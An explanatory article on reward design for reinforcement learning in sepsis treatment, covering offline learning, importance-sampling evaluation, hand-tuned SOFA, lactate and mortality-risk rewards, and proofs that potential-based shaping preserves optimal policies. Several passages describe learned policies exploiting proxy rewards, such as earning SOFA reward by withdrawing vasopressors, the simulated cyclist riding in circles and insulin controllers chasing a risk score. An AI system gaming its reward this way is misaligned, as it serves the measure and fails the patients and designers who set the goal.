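# Reward shaping as an alternative to ad hoc reward design in reinforcement learning

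## Rewards, policies and learning from patient records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by maximising the reward, a number it collects along the way. The reward function sets the reward for each step and is the only statement of the goal that the program gets. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function defines what the system should do and the learning algorithm determines how. People mostly write reward functions by hand, choosing terms and weights by judgement and adjusting them after seeing the resulting behaviour. This is ad hoc reward design, and it guarantees nothing about the final behaviour. Reward shaping starts from a reward that states the goal and adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. One strict form of shaping provably leaves the best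 behaviour unchanged.

Medicine is difficult for both reward shaping and ad hoc reward design because the outcomes that matter, such as survival, come late, and researchers may not try random treatments on patients. They also have to evaluate most learned treatment rules using old patient records.

### Sepsis as a decision problem

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but how much of each a given patient should get is not settled. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) framed dosing as a reinforcement learning problem with four-hour time steps. Later studies largely kept this set-up. *Exploring Time-Step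 Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen earlier sepsis studies, ten of which use only four-hour steps.

Such a set-up is called a Markov decision process. The *state* describes the patient at one moment. Komorowski and colleagues built it from 48 variables, such as vital signs, laboratory values, age and earlier illnesses, in the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital. They used up to 72 hours per patient, or at most 18 four-hour steps. The *action* is the treatment over the next four hours. Fluids come in five levels, from none to more than 530 mL, and vasopressors in five, from none to more than 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, which makes 25 possible actions. The *transition* is the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning for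 Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a prognosis. The *reward* here is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to summarize everything relevant in the patient's history, which is difficult. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters, used the clusters as states, and learned a policy. When they repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering, the new policies agreed with the original one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

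A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, or gives each action a probability, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Liu and colleagues liken it to a clinical protocol, though one that can take in far more detail about the individual patient. What a policy is supposed to maximise is the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over the whole course of treatment, with later rewards counting for less:

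$$G = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor is part of the goal because it sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of +100 at the eighteenth step is worth about 84 at the first step. With $\gamma = 0.95$ it is worth about 42, and a policy then scores noticeably higher if it gets survivors out of intensive care sooner or postpones a death.

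The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, a dose is worth the reward that immediately follows it plus the discounted worth of the best dose in the next state $s'$. Many algorithms start from rough Q-values and repeatedly move the left side of this equation closer to the right side. Once the values are correct, the best policy picks the dose with the highest Q-value in each state.

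### Sparse and dense rewards

The ±100 reward is *sparse*, meaning that it arrives only once, at the end of the stay. In the records that Gottesman and colleagues used, the average stay lasted 13 four-hour steps, so a typical surviving patient yields a single +100 for 13 choices, each among 25 doses. Some of those choices presumably helped, others made no difference, and one or two may have done harm. Working out which decisions deserve the credit is the *credit assignment problem*. The Bellman equation solves it in principle by passing value backwards one step at a time and averaging over patients, but this requires many patients. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis with blood sugar control in diabetes, where a reward for staying in range could arrive at every step.

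A *dense* reward is one given at most steps. For sepsis, it is usually built from the SOFA score and lactate. The SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score measures how badly a patient's organs are failing, with higher values for worse failure. Lactate is a substance in the blood that rises when tissues get too little oxygen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) rewarded falls in both and penalised rises, as well as rewarding survival.

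Such measurements give feedback within hours, but they are not the goal, and some also depend on the treatment itself. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the cardiovascular part of SOFA depends on the vasopressor dose. A program rewarded for lowering the SOFA score can therefore earn some of that reward by giving less of the drug, even if the patient is no better.

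### Learning without trying anything

Reinforcement learning normally involves *exploration*, in which the program tries an action with an uncertain outcome and corrects its estimate based on the result. A bad guess is harmless in a video game, but Levine and colleagues write that even a fully trained policy is a difficult prospect for clinicians, and that using a half-trained one on patients is out of the question.

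*Offline reinforcement learning* involves no exploration. The algorithm must produce a policy from a fixed set of records, which here contain the states, the doses that doctors chose and the outcomes. The policy is only useful if it differs from what the doctors did, but where it differs, the records don't show what would have happened. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions. They also point out that if the records contain no examples of a good treatment, it may be impossible for any algorithm to discover it.

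*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic Q-values given to combinations of state and action that the data do not contain. Suppose that in some state doctors nearly always gave one of two doses, and that the records support Q-values of 40 and 42 for them. A neural network also outputs Q-values for the other 23 doses, but these are little better than guesses, some too low and some too high. If one of them is 70, the "max" in the Bellman equation selects it, and the false 70 then feeds into the Q-values of every state that leads to this one. Because the max favours guesses that are too high, even errors that average out to zero produce a steady overestimate. A program that could explore would try the dose, get a worse result than predicted and lower the estimate, but a program that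 learns only from records cannot make this correction.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two copies of one algorithm on identical data. The only difference was that one copy chose the actions that generated the data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. Data from an expert did not help, because the algorithm soon moved to actions the expert had not taken and its value estimates diverged.

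Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from the sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all patients with high SOFA scores had received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway, so aggressive treatment got low Q-values. The records held no comparable untreated patients whose outcomes could have lowered the Q-value of doing nothing. Raghu and colleagues had seen their own policy differ from the doctors' decisions at high SOFA scores. They attributed this to the small number of such cases and advised against relying on the model for those patients.

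*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) lists several ways that current methods limit the problem: they lower the Q-values of rarely recorded actions, keep the policy close to the recorded ones, or avoid looking up unrecorded actions during learning. Sun and Tang, for example, exclude any dose whose estimated probability of being chosen by the doctors falls below a threshold. The drawback is that the policy can only recombine what doctors already do. Gottesman and colleagues think this is about the right ambition for retrospective data, which seems right.

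### Estimating how a new policy would have done

A learned policy's own Q-values are a poor guide to whether it is better than the doctors, for the reason just given. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared such Q-values with estimates from fitted Q-evaluation, a method that learns a separate set of Q-values for one fixed policy. Across about 450 training runs on Korean stroke records, the policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times larger.

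*Off-policy evaluation* is the general name for estimating a policy's value from data collected under a different policy. Its classic tool is *importance sampling*. Each recorded patient $i$ gets a weight, which says how much more likely the recorded doses would have been under the new policy $\pi_e$ than under the doctors' policy $\pi_b$:

$$w_i = \rho_0 \times \rho_1 \times \cdots \times \rho_{T-1}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{\pi_e(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

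Here $\rho_k$ compares the two policies on the dose that patient $i$ received at step $k$.

Ordinary importance sampling (IS) multiplies each patient's return by the weight and divides by the number of patients $n$. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{IS} = \frac{w_1 G_1 + \cdots + w_n G_n}{n} \qquad\qquad \hat V_{WIS} = \frac{w_1 G_1 + \cdots + w_n G_n}{w_1 + \cdots + w_n}$$

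Take two invented patients with two treatment decisions each, and no discounting.

| Patient | Return | Doctors' probability of the recorded doses | New policy's probability of the same doses | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (survived) | +100 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.9 | 1.6 × 2.25 = 3.6 |
| B (died) | −100 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

The doctors' average return is 0. For the new policy, IS gives (360 − 40) / 2 = 160, which is impossible, since no return can exceed 100. WIS gives (360 − 40) / 4 = 80. IS is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. On the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues got unweighted estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. WIS estimates always stay within the range of the observed returns, but they have a bias, which shrinks as data accumulate. With a single patient, WIS returns that patient's outcome, whatever the policy.

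In the example, patient A carries 90% of the weight after two decisions. Because the weights are products, the imbalance grows with every step. After 18 steps, a patient's weight is about 1,480 if the new policy gives each recorded dose one and a half times the doctors' probability, and about four millionths if it gives each dose half their probability. A deterministic policy picks exactly one dose at each step, so a single disagreement with the doctors sets the weight to zero.

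Researchers measure the damage by the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of patients who still contribute. A common formula is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which gives 1.2 for patients A and B. Gottesman and colleagues instead counted non-zero weights. Under the learned policy, an average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had one, and their stays were unusually short, at 3.7 steps against the usual 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose left only 167 patients with non-zero weights. Long courses of treatment reduce the effective sample size, but it can also be small when there are few decisions. Rhee's stroke patients had only two decision points, and their effective sample size was still 0.21% of 44,894, or about 94 patients. In those records, doctors chose the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest.

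Small effective samples can also make poor policies look good. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, the policy that looked best was never to give fluids or vasopressors. The only patients who matched it were those whose doctors had seen no need for treatment. Sun and Tang, who scored survival as 100 and death as 0, found that WIS estimates were close to 100 when the effective sample was small and fell as it grew. Since 94% of their patients survived, an estimate near 100 may mean little more than that the few patients who counted towards it all survived. They therefore set a minimum effective sample size before choosing a policy, and mixed 10% of the doctors' behaviour into each policy to avoid zero weights.

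The headline figures in this field therefore need some care. Komorowski and colleagues used WIS to estimate their policy's value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors, on records from 128 other hospitals. Three members of that team also signed Gottesman and colleagues' warnings in the same year. The weights are also correct only if the state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, and larger samples would not fix an omission. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) applied a standard check from causal inference to the sepsis problem, testing whether patients who received different dose sequences look alike after reweighting. They conclude that either the studies run a high risk of bias or the check is too noisy over so many steps. They argue that the existing studies cannot be called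 statistically robust in either case.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

The word "shaping" comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's animal training, in which a pigeon first got food for turning slightly towards a spot, then only for moving closer, and finally only for pecking it. The trainer stopped rewarding the early steps as the bird improved, but a reward function in a computer program usually keeps rewarding them, so it matters whether those rewards change the goal.

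Loosely, any dense reward can be called "shaped", which is how Raghu and colleagues use the word for their SOFA and lactate reward. Strictly, shaping means adding a term to a base reward so that the best policy under the sum is also the best policy under the base reward alone. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that an added term guarantees this, whatever the transitions are, exactly when it equals the discounted change in some score of the patient's state, which is called *potential-based shaping*. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) checked the sepsis reward of Raghu and colleagues and found that it does not meet this condition. The policy that earns the most under that reward may therefore not be the one that saves the most patients, even with unlimited data and perfect Q-values.

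## Hand-picked rewards in medicine and how they fail

Three of the best-known sepsis studies used the same American database, MIMIC-III, and let the program choose from a similar grid of 25 doses, but each used a different reward. In each study, the researchers chose the reward's terms and numerical values themselves. Komorowski and colleagues rewarded survival alone. Raghu and colleagues added terms for organ failure and lactate. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) used a reward for reductions in the predicted risk of death.

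### Survival as the only reward

The AI Clinician, a program by Komorowski and colleagues, received only one reward per patient, a final +100 for survival at 90 days or −100 for death. Because there is only one reward, its size doesn't matter, and ±1 would lead to the same policy. The discount factor does matter, and the team set it at 0.99 so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. The reward leaves out disability after discharge and the side effects of vasopressors.

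It also ignores what the patient wants, a problem the team did recognise. Doctors who withdraw treatment are no longer aiming at survival, so a program that assumed they were would learn spurious doses from their decisions. The team therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and found a man this rule had missed. He had advanced lung cancer, and he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care 12 days after his data ended. Ji and colleagues point out that his doctors may already have been aiming at comfort. The program was still maximising survival, and in every course it simulated for him, he was alive at 90 days.

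A second problem is the timing of the reward. The code cuts each record off after 20 four-hour steps. If the patient is still in intensive care, it moves them straight to "survived" or "died" and assigns the ±100 reward. In the processed data, a critically ill patient on high doses therefore seems to leave intensive care at that point. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before discharge. Among courses that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on vasopressors at the end of only 4.9% of real ones, compared with 52.8% of simulated ones. Ji and colleagues suspect that the cut-off and the coarse time steps cause this difference.

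The learned policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. In the hospitals used for testing, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. It recommended some of that extra treatment on the basis of very few patients. Ji and colleagues examined one state in which doctors usually gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor. Of the patients treated that way, 148 survived and 13 died, an average reward of about +84. The policy recommended a much more aggressive combination that only six patients had received. All six survived, so their average reward was +100.

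### SOFA and lactate

Raghu and colleagues gave +15 for surviving the stay in intensive care and −15 for dying. At every earlier step the program received

$$r = C_0\,\mathbb{1}(\text{SOFA}' = \text{SOFA} \text{ and } \text{SOFA}' > 0) + C_1(\text{SOFA}' - \text{SOFA}) + C_2 \tanh(\text{Lactate}' - \text{Lactate})$$

where the prime marks the next step, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The constants are $C_0 = -0.025$, $C_1 = -0.125$ and $C_2 = -2$. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 10 to 8 while lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L, the reward is 0.25 + 1.52 = 1.77.

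The team report that they "experimented with multiple parameters" and wanted the intermediate rewards small enough not to overshadow the final ±15. That is a reason to keep the constants small, but it doesn't determine their relative sizes. A fall in lactate of 1 mmol/L earns as much as a fall of 12 points in SOFA, half of the 24-point scale, which is a weighting an intensive care doctor seems unlikely to propose. The paper also says that a good reward should penalise high SOFA scores, yet the $C_0$ term subtracts the same 0.025 whether the score stays at 20 or at 1.

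The tanh causes a stranger problem. It limits the penalty for a sudden large rise in lactate, so a level that jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four earns about +4 in total, although the patient is back where they started. (A simulated cyclist in an often-told case collected reward by riding in circles, thanks to a similar loophole.)

This reward leaves out what happens after intensive care and includes no penalty for using the drugs. The choice was not obvious even to this group, which had used plain mortality a few months earlier in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), according to Lu and colleagues, whose study is discussed below. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) repeats the new formula and its justification.

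SOFA is still a common choice. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* builds its sepsis reward from a smoothed version of the score, on the grounds that doctors can interpret it and that it suits step-by-step decisions better than a final outcome does. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) uses a similar reward and adds a safety limit on lactate of 8.5 mmol/L. Its program also sets the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. SOFA's lung component divides the oxygen level in the blood by that fraction, so two of the program's three controls are direct inputs to the score it is meant to improve.

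### A predicted risk of death

Peng and colleagues avoided choosing a weight for each measurement. They trained a small neural network to predict a patient's probability of death, $f(o)$, from the current measurements $o$, and rewarded the fall in the log-odds of death from one step to the next:

$$r = L(o) - L(o'), \qquad \text{where } L(o) = \log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}$$

This is less ad hoc than picking constants, since the network fits the weights to recorded outcomes. The log-odds scale is still a choice, though, which the team made because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. On this scale, cutting a patient's risk from 50% to 40% gives a reward of 0.41 and cutting it from 2% to 1% gives 0.70, even though the first change would save ten patients in a hundred and the second would save one. *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*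 has a closely related design, which uses log-odds of death as a running cost on the advice of clinical colleagues, and notes that there is little clinical literature on what to optimise in sepsis.

Peng and colleagues' reward uses a patient's predicted risk of death, not whether the patient actually died. A patient who dies after a reassuring last set of measurements therefore counts as a success. The predictor's accuracy on test data was 73.1%. The team explain that they used predicted risk because they could not reliably evaluate policies trained directly on mortality. They also left the patient's history out of the prediction so that doctors could interpret it more easily.

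Peng and colleagues' deep-learning policy chose the maximum dose of both fluids and vasopressors 3.8 times as often as doctors did. They attributed this to errors of the neural network and urged careful clinical judgement.

### Changing one choice at a time

One policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor, another used vasopressors sparingly, and a third gave more of both. The three teams used different algorithms and different descriptions of the patient as well as different rewards, so the rewards alone may not explain these differences.

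In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) separated the effects of these choices. Using data from 7,956 sepsis patients, they started with a baseline close to Peng and colleagues' design, with the log-odds reward, hourly steps and a network that summarised each patient's history, including past treatment. They then varied parts of the design and trained each version five times from different random starting weights. Since nobody knows the right policy, they compared how often each version recommended each of the 25 doses.

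| Change from the baseline | Effect on the recommended doses |
|---|---|
| Long-term reward in place of log-odds | More high fluid doses; under one weighting, the maximum 40% of the time |
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluids alone 34% less often |
| No record of past treatment | Vasopressors at every single step |
| A different, equally standard network for the history | Fluids much more often |
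| New random starting weights, nothing else | Noticeably different vasopressor doses, similar estimated value |

The long-term reward combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and Lu and colleagues tried several weightings of the two. Every weighting led to more high fluid doses than the baseline, and the choice of weighting also made a considerable difference. Policies trained on the long-term reward varied more between random starts. One limitation is that the team had to pick the best of these policies using the policies' own Q-values, because the team's usual estimator could not handle the long-term reward.

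Lu and colleagues offer an explanation for only one of these effects. Too much fluid or vasopressor does cumulative harm, and doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. If the program has no record of earlier doses, further treatment looks safer than it is. Three earlier deep-learning studies of sepsis left out past treatment.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone designing a reward by hand. If a researcher changes a constant, retrains, and sees more sensible doses, the improvement may come from the new constant or from the new random start.

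### Less treatment for the sickest

Policies trained with all three kinds of reward undertreated the sickest patients. With the SOFA-lactate reward, Raghu and colleagues' policy departed from the doctors' at SOFA scores above 15. With the log-odds reward, Lu and colleagues found that doctors commonly gave the sickest patients maximum doses of both drugs, while the programs rarely did. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the same programs were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same undertreatment with a reward for survival alone. They attributed it to the records having almost no untreated patients this ill, an explanation that also applies to the SOFA-lactate reward.

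Among patients with SOFA scores above 15, high doses often precede rising SOFA scores, rising lactate and a final reward of −15, which lowers the Q-values of those doses. The records have little data on low doses for these patients, so the network estimates those Q-values from other patients, who were mostly less ill and did well. The low doses therefore get higher Q-values, and the program recommends them.

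The SOFA term may also encourage stopping vasopressors. A patient on a high dose of norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, scores 4 points on the cardiovascular part of SOFA, while a patient with low blood pressure and no drug scores 1. Stopping the drug can therefore earn 3 × 0.125 = 0.375 at once, even if the blood pressure stays low. This is small compared with the final reward of ±15. The same pattern also appears when SOFA is not in the reward, so the missing data seem to be the main cause, and changing the reward would probably not have fixed the problem.

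The same problem occurred in the opposite direction in the case of the AI Clinician's six survivors. A high dose looked better than common practice because so few patients had received it.

### Trial and error

Researchers normally experiment with multiple parameters. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers on self-driving cars. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had arrived at their reward. All eight teams had followed roughly the same process of writing down a weighted sum and adjusting the weights or terms by hand until the car behaved acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully reported the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. Sepsis papers have similar gaps. Ji and colleagues found that the AI Clinician's code covered 80 hours per patient and used 47 variables, while the article reports 72 hours and 48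 variables.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts in a controlled study that imitated how they usually work. The experts tended to overfit, tuning the reward to one training set-up, and such a reward may work badly in another. They also tended to judge each combination of state and action separately, by how good it was compared with the others. But the algorithm maximises the total reward, and individual rewards that look sensible can add up to the wrong goal.

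Hand-picked rewards can seem reasonable and still favor the wrong policy. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for every four-hour step with normal blood pressure and 10 points for leaving intensive care alive. Without discounting, a patient with normal blood pressure throughout earns 16 points by leaving after 6 steps and 28 by leaving after 18. The best policy under this reward therefore keeps patients in intensive care after they have recovered.

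Researchers working from patient records get much weaker feedback than researchers working on self-driving cars, who can at least see a simulated car misbehave. Komorowski and colleagues and Raghu and colleagues both plotted mortality against the gap between the doctors' dose and the recommended dose. Mortality was lowest where the two doses agreed, though Raghu and colleagues found this only for patients with medium SOFA scores. This pattern is weak evidence for a policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shaped curve for a policy of random doses and for a policy of never treating anyone. The curve arises because sicker patients receive more drugs and die more often, and because the doses are grouped coarsely. A designer who tuned a reward until this curve looked right would therefore learn almost nothing about the reward.

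### A flawed reward in a glucose simulator

Simulators allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train a program on one reward and score it on another. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* for nine pairs of rewards in four settings: traffic, an epidemic, a video game and blood sugar control. They called the training reward the proxy and the scoring reward the true reward, and mostly varied the size of the neural network. In five of the nine pairs, the program ended up doing badly on the true reward. In four of those five, its performance dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

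The fifth case, blood sugar control, uses an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose monitor with noisy readings. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give. The proxy reward was a medical risk score reflecting the chance of dangerously low blood sugar. The true reward was the expected cost to the patient, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger networks lowered the risk further, but they used more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall. An emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they avoided.

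Whether this is a failure depends on the patient. Pan and colleagues had in mind someone with little money, who may well put cost first, but a well-insured patient might prefer the lower risk. The risk score is a respectable medical measure, but it leaves out cost, which some patients care about a great deal. A more capable program then goes further in lowering the score, still without taking cost into account.

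In most of the study's pairs, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, but in several of these, training on the proxy still reduced the true reward. This is worrying for rewards like SOFA and lactate, which researchers usually justify by their association with mortality. Such an association is a reason to consider a measure, but it doesn't make it safe to maximise.

### The case for writing rewards by hand

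Still, there is a good case for hand-written rewards, partly because their flaws are easier to find. Raghu and colleagues published their formula and constants, so one line of arithmetic is enough to find the odd exchange rate between lactate and SOFA. Peng and colleagues' mortality predictor may contain equally odd trade-offs, but they would be spread over several thousand network weights. A hand-written reward also takes almost no work to produce, and a clinician with no training in machine learning can object to it. Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to scrutinize rewards in this way, for instance by judging whether keeping vital signs within a range improves survival.

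Clinicians can also check the results. Ji and colleagues pick out patients for whom the policy recommends unusually aggressive treatment or predicts a surprisingly good outcome, then compare the simulated course with the medical notes, which is how they found the man with lung cancer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more formal check, a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a human stakeholder's preferences. The measure can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from what they really believe. *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez) narrows the choice beforehand, admitting only rewards whose policies do not perform too differently from existing practice and can be evaluated with confidence on the available records.

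*medR* (2026) finds no guidelines for designing effective clinical rewards. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, 2025) argues that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data, and that researchers should benchmark it, publish it and get credit for it as a contribution in its own right. This proposal seems sensible, if only because publishing the rejected reward constants would show how much tuning went into the final ones.

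The case for a hand-picked reward is strongest when the reward is based only on survival. Hardly anyone disputes that survival is better than death, and there are no weights to get wrong. Doctors can name the exceptions, such as comfort care, in advance. Most of the AI Clinician's strange recommendations seem to come from sparse data and the way the team processed the records, and a more complex reward would not have fixed either problem.

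The drawback is that an outcome gives little information about the decisions that led to it. Peng and colleagues stopped using mortality as the reward for that reason. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a related problem with programs that gather information over several turns before choosing an action. Such a program can raise its average score by asking fewer questions or by choosing an aggressive action in every case, without learning to investigate a case properly. The paper recommends giving credit for useful intermediate decisions as well. But someone then has to decide how much credit each decision gets, and a poor choice can change which treatment scores best.

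## Potential-based shaping and why it keeps the best policy

A designer can give credit for intermediate progress without changing which treatment scores best, provided the program loses the credit again when the patient loses the progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this idea exact. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which scores how promising the state is. For a step from $s$ to the next state $s'$, the program receives the base reward $R$ plus the shaping term

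$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding this term to the base reward does not change the set of optimal policies, whatever the potential, base reward or transitions. Any other kind of added term changes the optimal policy in at least one decision problem.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) points out that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy remains the best.

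### Two proofs that the best policy stays the same

Take a course of treatment that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$. Its shaping terms, discounted like any other reward, add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, with a plus sign when the patient arrives in the state and a minus sign when the patient leaves it, and the two cancel because their discounts match. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a patient's states have potentials of 2, 5 and 3, then 0 when treatment ends. The three shaping terms are 2.5, −2.3 and −3, and their discounted sum is 2.5 − 2.07 − 2.43 = −2, the starting potential with its sign reversed. A treatment that started from the same state but led through much worse states, or took thirty steps, would also give −2.

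The term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero in an endless course of treatment if the potentials are bounded, and it is zero in a course that ends if the final potential is zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can change because it depends only on the patient's initial condition. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) notes that this protects near-optimal policies too, so a policy that falls 3 points short of the best before shaping still does afterward.

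The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill against gravity depends on the starting and ending heights, not the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalizes this comparison, with the discount factor included.

A different proof starts from the Bellman equation for the base reward, where $Q^*$ stands for the Q-values of the optimal policy. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ on the right:

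$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big) \right]$$

Moving $\Phi(s')$ inside the max is allowed because it is the same for every action $a'$. Now write $\hat Q$ for $Q^* - \Phi$. The line becomes

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R + F + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') \right]$$

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With $\gamma$ below 1 this equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-values after shaping are the old ones minus $\Phi(s)$. If three doses had Q-values of 40, 42 and 35 in a state with potential 30, they now have 10, 12 and 5, and the second dose is still the best. For some algorithms the shift even has the same effect as a different choice of starting Q-values, according to Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

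### Why no other form is always safe

A reasonable-looking bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose a hospital gives its program 1 point whenever a patient moves to a less intensive ward, with a discount factor of 0.9. Moving a patient from intensive care straight to the general ward earns 1, while stopping at an intermediate unit first earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If the direct route is better under the base reward, but by less than 0.9, the bonus reverses the choice.

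The general proof uses the same layout. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a compact version, modelled on the original, in a paper that extends the theorem to several learners at once. Take three states, with a direct route from $s_1$ to $s_3$ and a detour through $s_2$. Nothing more happens after $s_3$. The detour collects more shaping reward than the direct route by

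$$\Delta = F(s_1,s_2) + \gamma F(s_2,s_3) - F(s_1,s_3)$$

If $\Delta$ were zero for every choice of $s_1$ and $s_2$, the shaping term would be potential-based, because setting $\Phi(s) = -F(s,s_3)$ would recover the formula exactly. A term that isn't potential-based must therefore have a non-zero $\Delta$ somewhere. Suppose the base reward is $\Delta/2$ for the direct route and 0 for the detour. If $\Delta$ is positive, the direct route is better by $\Delta/2$ before shaping and worse by $\Delta/2$ afterwards. If $\Delta$ is negative, the detour is better before shaping and the direct route is better afterwards. In the ward example $\Delta$ is 0.9, so the proof's base reward for the direct route would be 0.45.

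The proof depends on being free to choose both the transitions and the base reward. Ng and colleagues say in their abstract that other transformations may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). For example, the ward bonus is harmless if the hospital has no intermediate unit, or if the direct route is known to be better by more than 0.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of changes that keep the optimal policies in a given task, which includes more than potential-based shaping.

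Partial knowledge of the transitions may not help, though. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows only that certain transitions are impossible, such as jumping from one corner of a grid to another. They prove that potential-based shaping is still the only safe additive form, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. Sepsis researchers are arguably in a similar position, since they can rule out some transitions but have to estimate the rest from records. A sepsis reward that fails the test may still produce a good policy, but the guarantee no longer applies.

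### The bicycle that rode in circles

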